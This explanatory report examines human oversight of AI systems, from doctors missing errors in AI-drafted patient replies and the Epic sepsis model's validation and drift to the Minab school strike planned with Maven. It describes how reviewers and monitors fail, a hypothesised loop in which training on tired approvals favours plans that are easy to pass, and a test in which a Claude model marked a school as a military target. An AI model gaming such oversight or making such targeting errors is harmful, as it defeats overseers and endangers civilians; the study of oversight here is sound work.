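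Human review matters even when errors are rare, if some of them could kill someone. *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, a Mass General Brigham study of replies to patients drafted by GPT-4, an older model, reports that 7.1% of the drafts could have put the patient at risk if nobody had edited them. For 0.6% of the drafts, the risk was death, usually because the draft failed to tell the patient to seek care immediately. A reviewer who only checks every message for urgent symptoms could prevent most of that harm.

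### Drafts that nobody requested

In the diagnostic trials, doctors saw one case and one AI answer at a time, much as they would with an invoked tool. Patient messaging is closer to an embedded system, because hospital software can draft a reply to every incoming message before a doctor opens it.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 practising primary care doctors review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one ignored signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

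Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less careful. The exercise suggests that doctors catch each error at most 35% of the time, well below 60%. Medical Economics mentions no comparison group who wrote replies from scratch, so some of these doctors might have missed the diabetic emergency even without the AI.

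The last two errors mix commission with omission. The patient's message, including the warning signs, was on the screen, but the draft offered a harmless explanation and the doctor had to notice what it left out. Editing a draft may not remove its influence. Mass General Brigham notes that in the GPT-4 study, the replies that doctors edited resembled the AI's drafts more than the replies doctors wrote themselves.

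Unrequested drafts also take time to read. At a large health system in New York City, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they received between October 2023 and August 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the software drafted replies to all messages, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Correcting a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply, according to researchers who analysed 146,000 patient-doctor conversations (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

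Doctors in ordinary practice don't always copy what the AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps move patients from primary care to specialists. A statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at separating the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of whole sets of notes could still miss a few patients for whom a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion.

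The diagnostic results may not apply to a threat map or a ward alarm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, while the doctors in its study received suggestions during a live simulated conversation. In the Pakistani trial, half of the altered group's suggestions were wrong, whereas a watch officer might see one wrong entry in fifty and be less attentive. But the officer works with the same system every day and may learn how it behaves, which a doctor in a 75-minute experiment cannot. The trials also provide almost no evidence about pure omission errors, because the doctors were always told which case to look at.

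### Overseers who do the AI's work again

Human overseers can also fail by checking too much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had all graded students' work before. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

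Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. One blamed old habits, since the answers looked exactly like the exams they used to grade. Those who graded everything could not finish and described feeling frustrated, useless or bored. Later the participants turned to smaller sets, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students who would fail because of a harsh AI grade. One participant who looked for unfair fails found the work more satisfying than others in the same group did.

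The participants then designed on paper the screens they would have liked. All four groups sorted or filtered the answers so that an overseer could start with the important ones. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons beside each answer, because these encourage people to grade everything again. Another idea was to show the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which could reveal where it is weak. Some participants wanted the AI to have a name and a face, but Faas and colleagues warn that this might make overseers less critical.

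The study drew 12 points for designers from the workshops and research on job satisfaction, including variety in the work, clear feedback, some choice of method and contact with other overseers. It did not measure whether any of these designs helps people find more errors. It does identify a practical conflict, because a reviewer who forms an independent view of every item repeats the work that the organisation installed the AI to avoid.

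### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that overseers need. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". The irony is that operators get less practice as machines do more, but must still take over when something unusual happens.

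One argument is that someone supervising an AI agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's steps, follow its plan and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. After enough approval requests, the argument goes, people stop reading them closely. They also stop searching for evidence, comparing explanations and doing the underlying task themselves, so those skills weaken, and newcomers may never acquire them.

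Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the developer records the approval as a success, and training then favours plans that read smoothly. The next version's plans are easier to approve without thinking, whether or not they are better.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiments. It cites research on skill loss and overreliance, reports by programmers who find themselves approving changes they barely understand, and a small body of work on thinking habits, including brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers were using AI to do the work, not overseeing it, so that study supports the claim only indirectly. Mitchell and colleagues correctly present the feedback loop as a hypothesis.

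They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks people to authorise actions, and that agents change faster than people's habits. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They accept this, but say that tired readers may not use them. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on careless approvals could make the problem worse.

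In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. If junior staff always work with the AI switched on, a hospital could run short of the people who best resist its mistakes. The shortage would take years to show up, and the hospital would need to test its staff without AI to detect it.

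Pierre Vandier, the French admiral who leads NATO's transformation command, said that users must remain able to critique what AI shows them. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior official who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings suggested that the pace of adoption may explain why safeguards for users' judgment are missing. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it.

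### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, and the organisation gets a record of what people thought without the AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, but the protection is far from complete. The dermatology physicians recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. Because none of them saw the AI's answer first, the study can't show how much worse they would have done in that order.

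This approach takes almost as much work as doing the job without AI, so a headquarters could do it only for a few important entries, such as those that would redirect a convoy. It would also have to hide the platform's entry until the officer had looked at the raw images, but an officer who has been watching the live map all morning will already have seen it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so people may also resist.

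### Showing evidence and warnings

Showing reviewers evidence beside each claim helps when the evidence is sound. In the dermatology study, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians whose initial answer was wrong switched to CORA's correct answer in 76.9% of cases when they thought the citations supported it, and in 34% when they saw no support.

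The same citations seemed to make wrong answers more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and physicians saw no support for its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those already convinced by it may have read the citations generously. Even so, someone needs to check separately whether a citation supports the claim, and few people on a busy ward will have time to do that.

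Explanations have given mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases without AI or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 over a bare diagnosis. The list brought no clear gain. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, 80% of the radiologists' answers matched the wrong diagnosis with the list, compared with about 30% with the other two outputs.

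Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations.

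Warnings about specific answers may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each answer, a green, amber or red light with a score averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

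The trial tested the two cues together, so how much of the improvement came from the light alone is unknown. The light requires three extra model runs for each answer. Its main weakness is that the three models might make the same mistake, in which case the light would show green for a false answer and give the reviewer a new reason to believe it.

### Planted errors, written reasons and rotation

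An organisation can plant known errors in a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. The trials in Pakistan and the simulated inbox used planted errors to measure doctors' performance, but neither tested whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert.

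Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If an officer's true catch rate is 60%, a test with 25 planted errors will usually give a result between 40% and 80%. With 100 errors, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but reviewing them at 6 minutes each takes ten hours of the officer's time. The headquarters must also guarantee that a battery planted as a test never reaches the route planner. Staff may learn to recognise the planted errors, or object to a form of surveillance that managers could later use to rate their performance.

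The officer might have to give written reasons before approving an entry, for example by saying what evidence would change their mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such questions for high-stakes moments, but give no figure for how many more errors officers catch by answering them. If the answer adds two minutes to a 6-minute check, four officers can review 30 items an hour instead of 40. Under pressure, officers may also paste in the same sentence every time or ask a chatbot to write it, and an auditor reading the log would have trouble telling these answers from ones the officer had thought about.

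Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, together with enforced breaks and shorter shifts, mainly because it doesn't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. They report no measured effect for it either. An officer who plots enemy positions by hand for one shift in five would keep some practice, and the results could show whether people still reach the right answer without the platform. Work would be slower during that shift, and it would require an extra handover, at which the new officer may not know why a colleague had doubts about the battery.

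## Overseeing the system when each output cannot be checked

A headquarters may be unable to staff ten reviewers around the clock, or its reviewers may miss as much as the doctors in the simulated inbox did. It still needs to know whether its threat map is fit to use. It can examine the platform as a whole, as a factory tests a production line by sampling what it makes. This oversight runs in a cycle. The headquarters decides what staff may use the map for and how often it may be wrong, approves each version before anyone relies on it, and checks samples of its entries. It also compares entries with what later proved true, watches for drift, and restricts or withdraws the platform if it breaches a limit.

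### Permitted use and version approval

The headquarters might let staff use the map to route supply convoys but not to choose targets, and allow at most 1% of entries to be wrong. It should write these limits down before the platform goes live, because officers who have worked for months with a map in which 3% of entries are wrong will find reasons to accept that rate. Marking a battery where there is none usually leads to a detour, while missing a real one can get people killed, so the two errors need separate limits.

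A change to the prompts, rules or data feeds counts as a new version, just as a change to the model does. The safest way to test a new version is a silent trial, in which it runs on live data but nobody sees its outputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial that ran for more than five months at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals before they considered using the model. An organisation that already relies on a system may be unable to run such a trial. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that four other US health systems could not silently test the old and new versions of the same model side by side because their staff depended on the alerts.

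The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, can approve some future versions of an AI device in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell a device may include a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing submission for each one. The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding on manufacturers.

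For example, the maker of a tool that finds bleeding on brain scans might plan to retrain it every year and release each new version only if it still finds 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA would judge the test before the new version exists, so its approval would be only as reliable as the test. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the test scans would still need to check the new version.

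### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers at the headquarters check 300 randomly chosen map entries over a week and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* entries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 entries and a true rate of 1%, that chance is still about 5%. Statisticians conventionally treat 5% as the cut-off, so a rate of 1% is roughly the highest that the clean sample leaves plausible. The same calculation gives a shortcut for any sample without errors:

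$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the "rule of three" because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In a shift of 1,200 entries, a 1% error rate would mean 12 wrong entries, even though the reviewers found none in their sample.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 60%, the plausible maximum rises to about 1.7%, or 20 wrong entries a shift. The entries must also be independent, so 50 successive versions of the same false battery count as one error. An update to the platform restarts the count, because the old sample came from a version that no longer runs.

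Checking 300 entries at 6 minutes each takes 30 hours. To bring the plausible maximum error rate down to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 3,000 entries and find no errors, which would take 300 hours.

Sampling and observation are impractical ways to rule out rare, grave errors. If one entry in 10,000 would send a convoy into an ambush, the platform would issue such an entry about every eight shifts, but a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of containing one. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a car software architect gives his target as one failure per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this by observation alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by a single car.

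Testers therefore have to create the dangerous situations themselves. In an isolated copy of the platform, they could enter one lorry's picture twice, give a sensor the wrong clock, or send the morning summary back in as a new report, and vary each case hundreds of times. These tests show how the platform handles the faults testers thought of, but they can't reveal other faults or show how often any fault occurs in service, so the headquarters still needs random samples.

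### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can compare a warning system's outputs with what later happened to the patients. They have done this most thoroughly for a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

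*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight alerted patients developed sepsis. Of the patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, so in 93% of sepsis cases it added nothing to what doctors were already doing.

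The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic and the Michigan study had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which departments use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, when they recognised it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's own suspicion could raise the score. Singh's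 group used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

A hospital could not have learned this from Epic's information sheet alone. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same pattern across the company's prediction tools, which scored lower and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

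### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

The 2026 study of four health systems tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When each site set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the share under the old version. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's could miss many cases or send its nurses far too many alerts. At Michigan, 30% of patients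 with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic considers the score unreliable at that point, so the model could not have flagged them in time.

The figures look worse to a nurse who has to answer each alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in two ways at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, counting only the last eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis. It gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The second method tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common way to reduce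 the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later true one.

This preprint tested the model without local retraining. The Mass General Brigham trial used a locally retrained version, and its hour-by-hour figure was 0.84. The hospitals and methods differ, but the gap suggests that retraining is worth the effort.

The Mass General Brigham results also show how an average can mislead. The overall AUC was 0.89, but two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The 1,397 obstetric admissions included only one case of sepsis. Their AUC was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another, and neither figure is useful for judging whether the model works for women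 giving birth.

### When acting on an alert hides whether it was right

Comparing a model's outputs with later events becomes harder once people act on those outputs. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient never deteriorates, the records show a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a model therefore looks worse the more harm it prevents, and that a hospital might abandon a good one as a result.

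Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat them, and 20 of the 30 recover without deteriorating. The records show that 10% of the alerts were right, although the true figure is 30%. Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model changed the overall rate of deterioration:

$$\text{true share} = \text{observed share} - \frac{\text{change in overall rate}}{\text{share of patients flagged}} = 0.10 - \frac{-0.02}{0.10} = 0.30$$

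The correction worked in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, while the sepsis model makes one every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes, but once staff rely on the alerts, those patients might get worse care.

The sepsis studies also face the opposite problem. They count a patient as septic only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to order both. The alert would then be counted as correct partly because it was issued. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not rise after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely. A silent trial avoids the problem.

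A headquarters gets less evidence than a hospital about whether its system's outputs were correct. If the convoy takes the detour and arrives safely, nobody learns whether the battery existed. Somebody would have to examine the site later, along with sites where the map showed nothing.

### Watching for drift

Drift can build up over years. In one example from *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 was applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had with patients from the earlier period.

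Staff cannot measure accuracy until outcomes are known, but they can count alerts the same day, and a sudden change in the count is often the first sign of trouble. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model when COVID-19 arrived. Before the pandemic, 9% or 10% of patients triggered an alert each day. The share was 15% in the third week after the first COVID-19 case and 21% a week later. By then the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but their staff received 43% more alerts.

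The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained. Based on the average across 24 hospitals, an automatic warning set at 12% would have gone off in the third week. It would not have shown whether the model had become less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The change in alert volume was a reason to investigate, and the nurses' workload justified pausing the alerts in the meantime.

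Drift also can't explain the model's poor results in the 2021 validation, since all those patients had left hospital before the pandemic. A drift monitor that used the model's first months as its baseline would have shown nothing abnormal.

Few organisations seem to do this work. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for monitoring after release.

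### The radiologist, the safety officer and the committee

The people who see an AI system's individual errors are often not the people who can change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the two groups by dividing oversight into layers. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over days or weeks and changing the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

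In one example, an AI tool looks for bleeding on brain scans. A radiologist notices that the tool is wrong about one patient, overrides it and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer, who receives trends from many scans, sees that similar errors recur and considers what they mean for patients. The radiology governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients. If that is not enough, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor.

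Suppose each of twelve radiologists catches one bleed a month that the tool missed. Each may attribute it to chance, but an officer who collects all twelve cases might notice that most of the patients had recently had brain surgery. The officer can see this pattern only if the radiologists report their corrections. If they just fix the reports, their patients are safe, but the tool appears to the officer to be working well. Software could record each override automatically, together with the model version from the lineage record.

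Gaube and colleagues define the layers by role, so one person may work in two of them. They tried their template on four cases, including hiring, where it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Their framework came out of a seminar of researchers, and they haven't measured whether hospitals with these layers harm fewer patients than hospitals without them.

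### Switching the system off

In the radiology example, the clinical lead has the authority to suspend the tool, which works if the lead is reachable. A headquarters needs a rule that lets the watch officer pause the threat map at four in the morning without asking anyone, but allows only a more senior body to restart it. Officers should also face no penalty for pausing it if the alarm turns out to be false, or they will wait until they are sure.

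A pause has to reach the route planner, just as a rejection at a review gate does, or convoys will keep following a stored map that is no longer being updated. The headquarters could give each map entry an expiry time, so that the planner stops when the entries expire and refers the decision to a person.

Restricting a system is often better than shutting it down. A hospital can raise the alert threshold, mute alerts for one ward or exclude one group of patients. This keeps the useful part of the system running, but staff must know exactly what it no longer covers.

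When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, its nurses and doctors still knew how to look for sepsis themselves. Hospitals had long used simple rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. A headquarters could similarly return to plotting reports on a map by hand. But these methods may fail if nobody practises them. Officers who joined after the platform arrived may never have plotted a position under pressure, and units may have stopped sending reports in a form that people can read. Managers may also have cut the posts needed to do the work by hand.

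Staff are also most likely to need the fallback when work is hardest, as in the first weeks of the pandemic. There is little direct research on how well staff cope when they lose an AI system they use every day, so a headquarters would have to find out for itself. It could switch the map off without warning for a few hours during an exercise, then measure how long the staff take to produce a usable picture and how many positions they get wrong. If they can't manage, the headquarters can't realistically withdraw the platform, even if its rules allow it.

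### The patient behind the average

A patient whose bleed the tool missed may object that systemic oversight did not help her, and she may see a 1% error limit as permission to fail one patient in a hundred. Gaube and colleagues define systemic oversight as aiming to prevent future harm, and the hospital's error rate may have been within its limit when the tool missed her bleed.

One reply is that checking every output would not have reliably protected her either, since reviewers miss many errors. Staff may protect more patients by spending an hour removing the cause of a repeated error than by spending it reading outputs. This is a good argument about how to use staff time, but it doesn't answer her complaint. She can still ask why the hospital accepted the risk on her behalf, and whether patients like her always bear it.

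The second part of her question can only be answered with averages. A low score for one Black patient may look reasonable, and unfair treatment appears only when someone compares many patients. The study of the new sepsis model compared its performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which it was clearly better or worse after accounting for differences in sepsis rates. But each further division leaves fewer cases per group, eventually as few as the single case among the obstetric patients.

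A better response is to limit the damage any single output can do. The hospital can keep individual review for scans where a miss could kill, and the headquarters can block the route planner from moving a convoy because of one unconfirmed entry. These limits protect people before harm occurs but slow decisions somewhat. They do less for patients the system never flags, who depend on nurses still examining every patient, whatever the score.

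## The Minab school strike: one wrong record through several human reviews

The US military used the Maven Smart System, a real counterpart to the invented threat map, to plan the first attacks of its war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The main US military intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a strike, but nobody stopped this one.

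The most detailed account is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are anonymous officials who took part in an internal Pentagon inquiry.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up targeting with machine learning. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a US data-analysis software company, replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes the project's two main parts. One is a set of computer vision models that pick out vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite images. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings the feeds together on one screen.

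The Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor report, Albergotti (2026) explains that the system can suggest and rank targets and help choose the munitions, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. Its AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. A fixed site that has been on US lists for years enters the system with a classification that people gave it.

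### From an old classification to a strike

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. US intelligence had classified the compound as a military site years before the war. By 2017, the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report that Albergotti cites.

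At least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. The system the analyst used was not connected to the main intelligence database, which informs targeting, so the old classification stayed in place. Bloomberg describes the note as remarks about modifications to the site. It may have mentioned new walls without identifying a school.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials had also used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because seven years before the strike was early 2019, and the walls and play markings had appeared in commercial images by then. Perhaps the military's images were older than reported, or perhaps they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school. A newer image would have solved the first problem, but not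 necessarily the second.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to settle the target list. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit 13,000 within a month.

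The military calls the path from a proposed target to a strike the kill chain. Analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally take part in it. US Central Command, or Centcom, which carried out the strike, has built up a list of fixed targets over decades. Former officials told Albergotti that military lawyers examine this list and that reviewers recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They were describing usual practice, so their account does not establish who examined the Minab entry or for how long.

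Centcom also had a civilian harm mitigation team, which mapped the civilians around a target and suggested less dangerous ways to attack it. The Pentagon launched the programme for such teams in 2022 and ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Bloomberg's sources said that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the Minab site. They attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory. Even if the team had been included, its one remaining member could not have reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in the final days, since ten minutes per target would take about 167 hours.

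### The number of dead

Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, who gave a final figure of 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the 156 as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

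Other figures are higher. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (PressTV, Iranian state media, 2026) gave 168 in July. The prosecutor is an official of a country at war with the United States, but his count is close to Bloomberg's.

### Palantir, the record keepers and the people who relied on Maven

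Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts also told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

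In a CBS interview in October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's reporting wrong and said human error was the likely cause, though he also advised waiting for the final investigation (Asianet Newsable, *PLTR Stock At Record High*). In March he had credited AI with making the campaign "substantially more productive" (Small Wars Journal, *The First AI-Driven War?*, 2026).

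Albergotti's sources, who spoke six months before Bloomberg's investigation, blamed the people who gather intelligence and keep the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. A test by the evaluation company Vals provides some evidence against that. Vals showed AI models public satellite photographs of the walled-off school and asked for military targets. The worst performer, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the school in 69% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026).

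Iran gives the software a larger role. Its envoy accused the United States at the UN Security Council on 24 November of using Maven and Claude to identify and prioritise targets and supply coordinates, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). However, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack the school. Former CIA director David Petraeus believes a human made the decision with AI's help, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*.

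The American accounts conflict less than they seem to. The school got onto the list because people created the record and failed to correct it. Reliance on Maven, if the officials Bloomberg cited are right about it, helps explain why nobody removed the school.

Speed may also have contributed. Sankar told CBS that work that once took 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours, a cut from 4,000 hours to four, assuming 40-hour weeks. Much of the old time probably went to moving information between systems, which catches few errors. But a group of 50 is more likely than one person to include someone who knows, or wonders, what now stands on a site. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

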